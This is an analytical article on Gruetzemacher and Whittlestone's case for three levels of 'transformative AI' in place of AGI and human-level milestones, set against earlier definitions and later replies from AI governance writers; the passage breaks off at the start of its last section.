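# Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's case for "transformative AI" over AGI and human-level milestones

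## What "human-level AI", "AGI" and "transformative AI" meant before the paper

"Transformative AI" means artificial intelligence that changes society on a very large scale, whether or not it resembles a human mind. In *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence*, Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone (2022) argue that forecasters and policymakers should organise their thinking around such change, because AI could alter the world deeply and permanently well before any machine matches people in every area. They divide the possible changes into three levels, the highest of which is comparable in scale to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

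Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone circulated a first draft, *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, in November 2019, when Gruetzemacher was at Auburn University's business school and Whittlestone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The draft had two levels of transformative AI instead of the three in the final article, which the journal *Futures* published in 2022. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone took the term "transformative AI" from a small literature on AI policy, where it already had several meanings, and recommended it as a replacement for older terms that measure machines against people.

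### Definitions by comparison with people

Human-level AI is AI that matches human cognitive abilities. A July 2017 pilot study for *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter on American public opinion from the Center for the Governance of AI, used a typical definition: computer systems that operate with the intelligence of an average human being, and complete tasks or make decisions as successfully as the average person can. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) puts more weight on breadth. It is AI able to do most or all of the intellectual tasks a person can do, unlike a narrow system such as AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go. Definitions vary, chiefly over whether "most" is enough.

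Survey researchers needed a milestone that respondents could date, and they mostly asked about "high-level machine intelligence", though the threshold for it changed from one survey to the next. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, polled 2,000 American adults in June 2018, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers.

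| Survey | What the machines must be able to do | Whom they must match or beat |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Most human professions | A typical human |
| Grace and colleagues | Every task, unaided | Human workers, on both quality and cost |
| Zhang and Dafoe | Almost all tasks that are economically relevant today | The median human at each task |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, by many machines together | The median person paid to do the task in 2019 |

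Surveys have defined "high-level machine intelligence" differently, so their forecasts are not strictly of the same event. One definition requires a machine that equals a typical worker in most professions, while a much more demanding one requires machines that outperform every worker at everything for less money. The term is also nearly interchangeable with "human-level". According to a note in the Center for the Governance of AI chapter, many people would call the chapter's version human-level machine intelligence.

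All these definitions describe a system, or a collection of systems, by comparing it with people, and none requires the system to have any effect on the world. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later survey that kept the wording of Grace and colleagues, makes this explicit with the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". The milestone could therefore be reached before any firm had used the machines. Grace and colleagues expect profound social consequences if machines can do all tasks more cost-effectively, but this is a prediction about high-level machine intelligence, not part of its definition.

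Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone group human-level AI, AGI and related notions under "strong AI". In the 2019 draft they object that these notions assume what a system must look like before it can change society dramatically, and so imply that only human-level or very general systems deserve concern. The objection is better read as a point about attention, since a definition of AGI does not itself imply this. If AGI is the only milestone people track, they will tend to look for the large effects there.

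### Karnofsky's definition of 2016

In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. A grant-maker comparing causes wants to know how many people a development would affect, and how deeply. So in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) asked which developments in history had mattered most, and whether AI could compare with them.

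He settled on the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In his view, both changed civilisation fundamentally and permanently, and both seem to have come largely from new technologies and ideas that people developed using their intelligence. He added that it would be a mistake to dismiss another such event as unprecedented, since two have happened in roughly 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300. His rough definition was therefore that AI is transformative if it sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

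Karnofsky thought that this left a great deal of room for judgement, so he supplied a more detailed definition as well. AI counts as transformative under it if it meets any one of three conditions:

- AI systems can perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing some other technology, and that technology eventually gains wide recognition as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
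- AI systems can perform, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide, or for more than half of the world's wages, or both.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its centre becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

The word "unaided" makes the condition about scientists a test of what AI systems could do without human help. Karnofsky used it to clearly distinguish the systems he had in mind from those of 2016. He did not predict that laboratories would stop employing scientists, and he allowed that people and machines might make faster progress together. The date in the condition about jobs fixes the list of tasks, so an occupation that machines took over in 2025 would still count towards the total.

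Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other. Machines could meet the condition about jobs, for example, before anyone employed them and before they affected the economy. The conditions about science and AI-centred technology include the historic transition itself, so nobody could confirm that AI had met them until the transition was under way. The detailed definition therefore combines a capability-based test of what a system can do with impact-based tests of how it changes society. The capability-based test is close to high-level machine intelligence. Karnofsky still judged that anything meeting the detailed definition would "quite likely" meet the rough one. That seems reasonable for machines able to do half the world's paid work, though it depends on people using them.

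Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be less restrictive than AGI, high-level machine intelligence or superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system that met any of those definitions would probably meet the condition about jobs. But a system could also be transformative by outperforming humans in a small number of domains. It might read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments to test them, and so speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, while lacking many other human abilities. Or it might speed up only a few highly important areas of science. Karnofsky left open whether a system that removed most of the labour from interpreting surveillance data would count, because that would depend on how events played out.

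He gave two reasons for including such cases in the definition. First, their benefits and risks could differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention. Second, his view of when transformative AI might arrive relied on there being many routes to it, some of which do not require engineers to replicate most functions of the human brain. The definition also let him set aside whether a machine might have consciousness or emotions, since a system could cause major changes without either.

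People kept using the older terms alongside the new one. Our World in Data, a website that presents research to general readers, uses both "human-level AI" and "transformative AI" to help them imagine a very different future.

### How the term blurred

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's published article includes a table of four earlier definitions of transformative AI. Karnofsky's is the oldest. The others date from 2018 and January 2019, and they do not agree on how big a change has to be, or even on whether the definition concerns change at all. (The table in the 2019 draft had one of Gruetzemacher's own earlier definitions where Horowitz's now stands. It measured change by economically useful work, and the draft criticises it for setting only a lower bound.)

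Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, quotes Karnofsky's comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions to convey the stakes, but defines transformative AI more loosely as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". He explains in a footnote that writers use "transformative" for anything from a new industrial revolution down to the "mundane reorganization of industries", and that he deliberately chose a magnitude in between. He argues that a wider concept would let researchers in his field learn from the broader conversation about AI, most of which is not about revolutions. It would also keep them alert to small beginnings, since the first domesticated plants and steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. He acknowledges that a wider concept may also draw attention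 away from the most important impacts.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object that Dafoe's definition is circular, because a reader still has to ask what makes a change radical. The objection is fair for the one-line version that other authors would repeat. Dafoe does indicate in a footnote roughly how radical a change he means, but people tend to leave out footnotes when they quote a definition.

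Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) defines transformative AI by its capabilities, without reference to social change. It places AI on a continuum from narrow systems such as AlphaGo to superintelligent AGI. Transformative AI lies in between, perhaps nearer to AGI. It can go beyond a single narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. This definition is odd because the article's main theme is that a technology's effect depends at least as much on how armies and societies adopt it as on the technology itself.

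Zhang and Dafoe return to a definition close to Karnofsky's in magnitude, describing transformative AI as advanced systems whose long-term effects may be "as profound as the industrial revolution". The phrase comes from a description of their research centre at the back of the report, and their survey questions were about high-level machine intelligence. The report and Dafoe's research agenda appeared only five months apart, yet he put his name to a different size of change in each.

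Outside this small circle, people used the word even more loosely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point to a World Economic Forum report on how AI is transforming finance, a Brookings Institution report titled *How Artificial Intelligence is Transforming the World*, and the White House's summary of its 2018 summit on AI for American industry. Writing of this kind treats AI as already transforming things, and the changes can be as modest as a bank reorganising a department.

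Many such writers compare AI with electricity, which economists class as a general-purpose technology. The term covers technologies that are used across the whole economy, lead to further inventions and raise productivity widely. Electricity made possible the lightbulb, the telephone and many other products, and changed how factories worked. Horowitz and Dafoe both call AI a general-purpose technology. That is a large claim, but a smaller one than Karnofsky's. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone write in their draft that electricity and the internet transformed many parts of life without changing the nature of civilisation in the way farming did.

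Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, a short note of 1 June, reports that most people who encountered Karnofsky's definition misunderstood it, taking it to describe a smaller change than Karnofsky meant. He partly blames talk of a "4th industrial revolution", a phrase that Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum popularised. The phrase sounds like Karnofsky's definition but typically refers to something much smaller. The evidence for the misunderstanding is Open Philanthropy's own experience, not a survey, though people who coin a term are well placed to notice when others misread it.

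To show the magnitude he meant, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than any other on the chart, including those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars and the "second industrial revolution", which brought electricity and the internal combustion engine into general use. The chart omits the agricultural revolution because most of it happened before recorded history. Muehlhauser also distinguished when an impact becomes more or less inevitable from when people feel it. He suggested that the effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, before most of them had arrived. Similarly, developments in AI over a few decades might all but guarantee a transformation that takes much longer to unfold.

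Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's draft, which appeared five months after Muehlhauser's note, was an attempt to resolve this confusion. A minister who hears that transformative AI is ten years away could reasonably expect a new industrial revolution, a new electricity or better software for insurers, and would prepare differently for each. They also doubted that a historical comparison alone was enough for forecasting. Even with Karnofsky's examples, they wrote, it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to bring about change comparable to the industrial revolution. They kept Karnofsky's term and, like him, did not require human-like abilities, but they used the term for a lower level of change, comparable to that brought by electricity. This is the level below the highest of their three, which roughly corresponds to transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense.

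## The three levels of transformative AI, tested on hard cases

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count a change as transformative only if it is practically irreversible. They then place it on one of three levels according to its breadth (how many important aspects of life it affects) and its extremity (how large it is for its time). The levels cover welcome changes as well as disastrous ones.

### Practically irreversible change

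A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources of the time. Few social changes are irreversible in the strict sense. An industrial country could physically take down its power lines and go back to candles, but a group that tried to bring this about would fail, because homes, hospitals and water pumps depend on the grid and almost everyone would resist.

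Economists have a related idea called lock-in. Once many people have adopted a technology, it is hard for any one of them to leave while the others stay, so an early choice can outlast the reasons for it. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard layout, which dates from the typewriters of the 1870s. Typists learned it, employers bought the machines their typists knew, and manufacturers went on making them. The layout is clearly locked in, though economists dispute whether any rival is much better.

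QWERTY also shows why irreversibility is not sufficient. If manufacturers had settled on a different layout, life today would be much the same. A definition based on irreversibility alone would put the keyboard in the same class as electricity. The criteria of breadth and extremity are meant to exclude it.

The test's results can change because it refers to the means available at the time. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of colonialism, whose effects have arguably held many nations back for so long that economic equality seemed virtually impossible. Very advanced AI might erase those inequalities or strengthen them. This seems the right test for policymakers, who have to work with the means they have, but whether a change that AI brings about today is irreversible depends partly on what later AI will enable people to do.

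Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the requirement to exclude algorithmic bias, which they regard as reversible. Suppose a program for screening job applicants systematically marks down women. Its developers can retrain it, its users can abandon it, and plenty of people will press them to do so. Bias can be important and still fail the test, which is about changes to society rather than harm to individuals. An applicant who lost a career to the program, for example, may never get it back.

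The answer is less clear if one describes the change differently. Suppose that employers, banks and courts hand their decisions to algorithms for a generation and lay off the staff who used to make them. The bias in any one program might still be easy to fix, but the handover itself would be very hard to undo. The definitions give little guidance on whether "the change" is the bias or the handover.

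### The three definitions

With irreversibility in place, the levels are as follows:

- Narrowly transformative AI is any AI technology or application with the potential to bring practically irreversible change mainly in one domain of society, such as warfare. Its historical analogue is nuclear weapons.
- Transformative AI, the middle level, has the potential to bring practically irreversible change across all of society. Its analogues are electricity and the internal combustion engine. One indicator is a "productivity bonus", meaning a gain in productivity throughout the economy.
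- Radically transformative AI has the potential to bring change that is equally broad, and also extreme enough to compare with the agricultural or industrial revolution. Its indicator is a sharp break in long-run measures of human progress and well-being.

The middle level of transformative AI involves broader change than the narrow level, and the radical level involves more extreme change than the middle one. The levels describe the size of a change, and AI need not pass through them in order. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone illustrate the narrow level with AI surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, the middle level with the widespread use of learning algorithms, and the radical level with human-level AI. They present these placements as initial hypotheses for others to debate.

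Two scales ought to allow a fourth combination, a change that is extreme but confined to one domain. The scheme has no separate level for such a change and counts it as narrow however extreme it is, which is awkward in the case of nuclear weapons.

### Why the industrial revolution ranks above electricity

For the history of technology, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone draw on the work of Robert Ayres, who divided the period since the late eighteenth century into five technological transformations. Ayres (1989), in *Technological Transformations and Long Waves*, describes each as a cluster of connected advances that affected virtually all of economic life:

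| Beginning | Main technologies |
|---|---|
| About 1775 | Coal in place of charcoal and waterpower, canals, cotton, wrought iron |
| About 1825 | Steam power in factories and on railways |
| About 1870 | Steel, petroleum, electric power, the internal combustion engine |
| 1930s | Plastics, pharmaceuticals, television, aircraft, early computers |
| 1970s | Computing combined with telecommunications |

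Ayres notes that historians commonly group the transformations of 1775 and 1825 as the first industrial revolution. He thinks the transformation of 1870 could well be called the second. On this list, steam and electricity appear to belong to the same class of event.

The reason for ranking them differently comes from Muehlhauser's charts of human well-being, in which only the Industrial Revolution stands out. *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* gives the underlying figures. World output per head, in 1990 dollars adjusted for the cost of living, stayed between roughly $90 and $200 from ancient times until 1800, then rose to $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Average life expectancy may have varied by about five years across the pre-industrial era, but by 2000 it was about 36 years above the pre-industrial peak. Energy use, the escape from extreme poverty and the spread of democracy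 also turn upward shortly after 1800.

These figures are strong evidence that something exceptional happened, but weaker evidence for placing electricity a level below the industrial revolution. Output per head rose at least threefold in the nineteenth century and nearly tenfold in the twentieth, so most of the gain came after electricity and the combustion engine had arrived. Muehlhauser credits the industrial revolution because the curves bent around then, and he treats what followed as a continuation of the same event. He acknowledges that his assumption that the industrial revolution was the main cause of the change is "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove".

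The gap between the middle and radical levels depends on how we assign credit for growth. Steam and coal outrank electricity if credit goes to the technologies that changed the growth trend, but electricity might well belong at the radical level if each cluster of technologies gets credit for the growth it added. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest future research on why steam power changed society on a different scale from electricity, and part of the answer may be that steam came first.

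The indicator is also weak because it rests on a single case. Muehlhauser's charts leave out the agricultural revolution, so nobody can use them to check one of the two precedents for radically transformative AI.

### The productivity bonus

The middle level's indicator is convenient because economists already measure productivity, but it is a less reliable sign of a broad technology than one might expect. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2016), in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, review the theory of general-purpose technologies such as electricity and find that only early versions of the theory predicted an inevitable slowdown and then a surge. A general-purpose technology can renew growth without either. Bekar and colleagues therefore define such technologies by their technical characteristics rather than their effects on the wider economy, and accept that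 some marginal cases will stay uncertain.

In Ayres's history, the transformation that began in the 1930s was broad but came without much of a bonus. It affected consumers more than industry, bringing television, air travel and new drugs into ordinary life, and few people would call the result narrow or easy to reverse. Yet Ayres judged that its new industries were never important enough to drive the world economy. Most of the post-war expansion came from the further spread of steel, cars, petroleum and electricity.

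The bonus can also arrive late. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year in the 1890s, almost double the earlier rate, but firms and cities were investing so heavily in new equipment that capital productivity hardly improved before 1920. It then rose sharply, which Ayres attributes to the end of the building phase. Anyone waiting for that rise would have recognised the age of electricity about forty years after it began.

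None of this refutes the scheme, because the productivity bonus is an indicator and not part of the definition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call it an oversimplification to treat the bonus as the only result of the widespread use of learning algorithms. They think the effects on other parts of life may be at least as important to prepare for. But without the bonus, a forecaster at the middle level must rely mostly on judging how many aspects of life a technology has changed.

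### What changed between 2019 and 2022

The 2019 draft based its two levels, transformative and radically transformative AI, on three dimensions: generality, fundamentality and extremity. The published article keeps extremity, replaces generality and fundamentality with breadth, and adds the narrow level below transformative AI.

The new version is simpler and easier to apply, and its narrow level covers technologies that permanently changed one part of life. But without fundamentality, it leaves out the fact that some domains matter more than others because events in them determine what happens elsewhere. A permanent change in how a country is governed can spread to its schools, courts, newspapers and businesses, unlike a permanent change in how people play chess. Someone who counts only the areas of life a technology directly affects would rank the two equally, at least at first.

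The classification of nuclear technology also changed. The draft counted nuclear power, like electricity, as a general-purpose technology. The published article drops nuclear power from that category and uses nuclear weapons as its model of narrow change. The two versions don't strictly contradict each other, since a power station and a bomb are different applications of the same physics, but nothing happened to nuclear power between 2019 and 2022 that could explain its removal.

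The earlier classification was reasonable. The economist Vernon Ruttan (2006) lists nuclear power as one of six general-purpose technologies, together with aircraft, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries. Elsewhere he lists five, with nuclear energy and electric power as a single item. Nuclear energy is part of the broadest technology of the past 150 years if it is grouped with electricity, but it is one of several ways to generate power if it is considered separately. How broad a technology looks depends a good deal on where people draw its boundary, and this will also be true of AI.

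### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the scheme, although Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use them only as an illustration. The ranking fits what has happened since 1945. The bomb changed warfare and relations between the great powers, nobody has been able to abolish it, and most of daily life went on much as before. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that it does not seem to have led, at least directly, to technologies with broader effects.

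The change within warfare was certainly extreme. The historian Ian Morris scored the war-making capacity of the leading Western societies at 0.5 points in 1800, 5 in 1900 and 250 in 2000. By this measure, capacity grew tenfold during the industrialisation of the nineteenth century and fiftyfold in the twentieth. Morris calls the 1900 score a "guesstimate" and thinks half that figure would be just as plausible, which would make the twentieth-century rise even larger.

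The scores also cover aircraft, guided weapons and logistics, so they do not isolate the effect of the bomb. To give an idea of the bomb's power, Morris notes that the US Eighth Air Force dropped about 700,000 tons of explosive on Germany in three years, while a single Soviet missile in 1966 could carry a warhead equivalent to 25 million tons.

This measure of war-making is also one of the six that Muehlhauser uses for human empowerment and well-being. He chose it as a stand-in for technology in general, reasoning that people who can fly bombs around the world in hours can move passengers and goods just as fast. The choice is reasonable given how little long-run data exists, but it means that nuclear weapons, the model example of narrow change, contribute to one of the curves whose sharp break is supposed to identify radical change.

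The word "potential" in all three definitions creates a more serious difficulty. Nuclear weapons have the potential to cause a nuclear war, whose effects would be broad and severe. Muehlhauser says he would begin to worry seriously that a catastrophe might undo the gains since 1800 if the world lost 15% of its population within three decades, or about 1.1 billion people when he was writing. He admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary; he took roughly four times the combined death toll of the First World War and the 1918 influenza pandemic. He includes preventing a large-scale nuclear war among his examples of things that could matter on the scale of the industrial revolution.

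A nuclear war might not meet the requirement of irreversibility. The deadliest catastrophes in recorded history don't seem to have had a lasting effect even on the size of the world's population. They include the Black Death, which Muehlhauser estimates killed nearly 10% of humanity. Societies might also recover from a limited nuclear war. But Muehlhauser points out that nobody has seen a rapid loss of more than 10%, so past recoveries are poor evidence about a much larger loss.

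If a real possibility of permanent damage to civilisation is enough for the radical level, the definitions put nuclear weapons there. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place them at the narrow level, which suggests that they classified nuclear weapons by their actual effects. AI technologies have to be classified by their possible effects, because most of their effects lie in the future. Someone who uses nuclear weapons as a yardstick for AI is therefore comparing the actual effects of one technology with the possible effects of another.

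### Surveillance and autonomous weapons

The same difficulty affects the examples of narrowly transformative AI, and here Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge it. Widespread AI surveillance, they write, might produce a robust form of authoritarianism, and lethal autonomous weapons might lead to an unprecedented conflict between great powers. Either outcome would have consequences far beyond policing or warfare.

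Surveillance is the more instructive of the two because its effects could become broad without a catastrophe. Suppose a government used AI to identify every organiser of a protest before it took place. At first, the change would affect policing. But if it prevented any opposition from ever forming, the government could control the press, the universities and the economy for as long as it liked, and citizens would no longer be able to reverse the change. Muehlhauser similarly thinks global authoritarian rule could change the trends in well-being enough to count as transformative in his sense without killing a billion people.

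Every technology has distant effects, so a classification has to stop counting them somewhere, and where it stops decides the result. Surveillance stays at the narrow level if only direct effects count, but it could belong at any of the three levels if political consequences count too, depending on how many governments adopt it and how durable those governments become. Karnofsky met the same problem in 2016 and left surveillance undecided.

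### Precedents for the radical level

Nuclear weapons and electricity are technologies, or at least fairly compact families of them, while the agricultural and industrial revolutions are historical episodes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out this mismatch, noting that there is no clear evidence or consensus that any single technology has ever caused change on the scale of those revolutions by itself. Clusters of technologies seem to have done so, perhaps together with other social factors.

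Economic history does not support treating steam power, the obvious candidate, as an exception. The sociologist Jack Goldstone reports work by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam contributed little to overall British growth until after 1830, about when the industrial revolution ends in most textbooks. In Ayres's account of the earlier decades, canals, cotton and cheap wrought iron played at least as large a part as steam. Modern industries as a group look more important. According to Crafts, they contributed 0.46 percentage points of the 0.78% annual growth in British labour productivity between 1780 and 1860, though they were only a small part of the economy.

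Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reply that AI may not be a single technology either. They describe it as an underlying method that leads to a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and various kinds of robotics. Radical change might come from such a cluster or from one especially powerful system, such as human-level AI.

The reply is plausible, and it removes the worry that radically transformative AI would have to do what no technology has done before. It also makes it less clear what should be classified. The definitions apply to "any AI technology or application", which suggests looking at systems one at a time. If the precedents are clusters, it is more natural to classify AI as a whole, but a regulator could not tell from that classification which system to watch. An individual system might look unimportant yet be essential to a radical change, as a canal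 or a cotton mill would have looked in 1790.

### What "potential" costs

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone have a good reason to define the levels by potential. They want governments to prepare for large changes in advance, and a definition that required the changes to have happened would identify transformative AI only in hindsight. Defining the levels by potential also accounts for adoption. Two equally capable systems could affect society very differently, depending on who adopts them and how.

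The word "potential" does not convey how likely the change must be, how soon it must come or how much else has to go right. Muehlhauser mentions in passing the example of Heron, an engineer in the ancient Greco-Roman world who built a working steam engine. No industrial revolution followed, presumably because other necessary conditions were missing. Heron's engine had the potential to transform society in the sense that steam engines eventually helped to do so, but not in the sense that anyone of that era could have built railways and factories around it.

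A policymaker who adopted the first sense would have to treat many inventions as potentially transformative. The second sense is more useful, but applying it requires forecasting everything else the transformation would need, such as cheap materials, skilled workers and willing buyers. Two experts could agree about what an AI system can do and still assign it to different levels if one accepts a 5% chance of radical change within fifty years and the other requires a 50% chance within ten. To settle this, they would have to add a probability and a time period to the definitions, which contain neither.

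## The argument against AGI and human-level milestones, and the replies from AI governance

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone make four claims in favour of replacing the terms "AGI" and "human-level AI": the terms are poorly defined; they direct attention to human-like systems; change on the scale of electricity gets too little discussion; and levels of impact serve policymakers better than a capability milestone does. A search of preprints found no direct rebuttal of the article. The objections come mostly from people writing about AGI or about terminology in general.

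### How well defined AGI is

The complaint about definitions was easy to support in 2022, but several groups have since tried to make AGI measurable. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine existing definitions and replaced the single threshold with a grid. The grid separates narrow systems from general ones and compares their performance with that of skilled adults. A "Competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so excelling at a few does not raise it. In September 2023 ChatGPT and its rivals rated only "Emerging", the level below Competent. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI is the closest match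 to what most people had meant by AGI.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) went further and devised a score for AGI. They define AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its cognitive abilities. They adapted tests that psychologists give to people and gave equal weight to ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics and working memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

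The equal weights are an obvious weak point. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions could count as generally intelligent, however well it scored elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues had conceded that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid of Morris and colleagues, finds that existing tests still miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people, and it proposes another taxonomy.

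Definitions of AGI are far more precise than they were in 2022, but they don't agree any more than they did then. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The paper tested this claim against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The definitions based on task performance supported it, but the grid, the psychological tests and François Chollet's definition, which measures how efficiently a system learns new skills, did not. The economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. These verdicts vary widely, though Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and another reader might change one or two.

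The term "transformative AI" is also used inconsistently. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an AI governance specialist who complains that people sometimes use the term for a particular system and sometimes for a general state of the world. The specialist was criticizing common usage, not Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definitions, and also disliked "AGI" for sounding more specific than it is.

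Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definitions classify technologies and applications, so in their article the term refers to a system or a use of one. But a system's level depends on the state of society that could follow from it, so anyone applying the definitions has to consider both the system and that state. The two terms are about equally clear.

### Which systems get attention

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone contrast the usual focus on human-like systems with the approach of Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research. In 1965 Simon expected machines that could take over any human function in an organisation, and he discussed them in purely economic terms. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also describe how AI might bring radical change without a human-like machine, if many separate AI services, none of them general, could together do most of the work the economy needs.

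Someone who prefers the term AGI can accept all of this and keep using it. Hendrycks and colleagues caution that their score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy. They also list other strategically important kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One could engineer a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, another could run a cyber campaign against power grids, and a third could carry out all of AI research without human help. A further kind, "Replacement AI", would do almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical work.

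Such a list may guide attention better than the single word "transformative", because each item names something an evaluator could look for. But by offering it, the group that has done most to quantify AGI also concedes the substance of the claim, since it thinks some very dangerous systems could arrive before AGI.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give an example of a less general AI system having a greater impact than a more general one. They rate AI agents from 0 to 5 on several properties, including generality and "efficacy", which combines how much an agent can alter its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. Waymo's driverless car, which can directly hurt someone, gets 2 for generality and 4 for efficacy, while ChatGPT-3.5 gets 3 for generality and 2 for efficacy. These ratings describe individual agents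 and do not forecast social change. A chatbot with enough users might well change society more than a fleet of taxis.

Other critics reject AGI as a goal or milestone for different reasons. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to it as a goal for the research field. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly argue that very little would happen at first after somebody built AGI.

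They begin with the atomic bomb, which made a good milestone for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They argue that AGI would have neither property. After a system crossed some capability threshold, firms would still have to turn it into usable products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and legislators would have to adapt the law. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. They point out that even the Industrial Revolution brought average annual growth of less than 3%, and was remarkable because that growth continued for so long.

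Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about danger. They distinguish a system's capability, which is how well it solves the tasks people set it, from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. People decide how much power to give it. A very capable system with no access to money, laboratories or machinery would have little power. On this view, no level of capability makes losing control inevitable.

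The argument about diffusion is better supported than the argument about power because several historical cases back it. The argument about power depends on people continuing to withhold access even when granting it would be profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that businesses have good reasons of their own not to deploy AI without oversight, and that regulation can strengthen those reasons. They acknowledge that they could be wrong about whether AI systems will improve themselves without limit, and they want early warning if this starts to happen. Some of their examples of what AI agents could not do have become outdated since 2025, but the case for slow diffusion doesn't depend on them.

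Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone that AI will probably transform society long before it resembles a human mind in every respect, but they expect the transformation to take decades. They advise governments to concentrate on helping AI spread productively and safely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI might match the effects of electricity in much less time than electricity took, because so much information technology is already in place for it to work with, and they call for urgent preparation.

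A deeper disagreement is whether AI technologies can be classified by their effects at all. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone sort them by the change they could bring. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that long-term effects depend on what people do around a technology, and so are not a property of the technology itself. Narayanan and Kapoor do not discuss the three levels, but if they are right, "transformative" is as doubtful a label for a system as "AGI".

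### The neglected middle

The article's third claim was that people discussed either the immediate effects of AI or human-level and superintelligent machines, but rarely discussed change comparable to that brought by electricity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone added that a broader group of scholars might be willing to discuss this middle level, because many people believed that the most radical kind of AI was hundreds or thousands of years away, or impossible.

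A minister who wants to raise AGI no longer needs a politer word for it, because leaders of AI companies now discuss it openly. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, they have loudly predicted AGI within a few years and committed themselves to delivering it. Those leaders could be wrong, and they have a commercial interest in the subject.

The middle level has also become less neglected. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone named two technologies that might plausibly lead to it, offline reinforcement learning and large language models. In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns to make decisions from recorded data instead of by trial and error. Large language models were a specialist interest until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical about AGI, compare AI with electricity and the internet throughout their essay. This is what we would expect sceptics to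 do if the diplomatic argument is right, though Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "normal technology".

Short forecasts for AGI could revive the neglect of slower changes, since a government that expects AGI in two years may focus on that instead of on changes to work, schools and policing. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone left open whether lower levels of change would come first and serve as a warning, and they wanted governments to prepare for either case. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI spreads slowly, then regardless of what the laboratories announce, governments will be dealing with the slower changes for decades.

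### A test that works in advance

The last claim is that levels of impact help policymakers prepare and decide where to put resources. Regulators also need to know, before a system's release, whether a rule applies to it.

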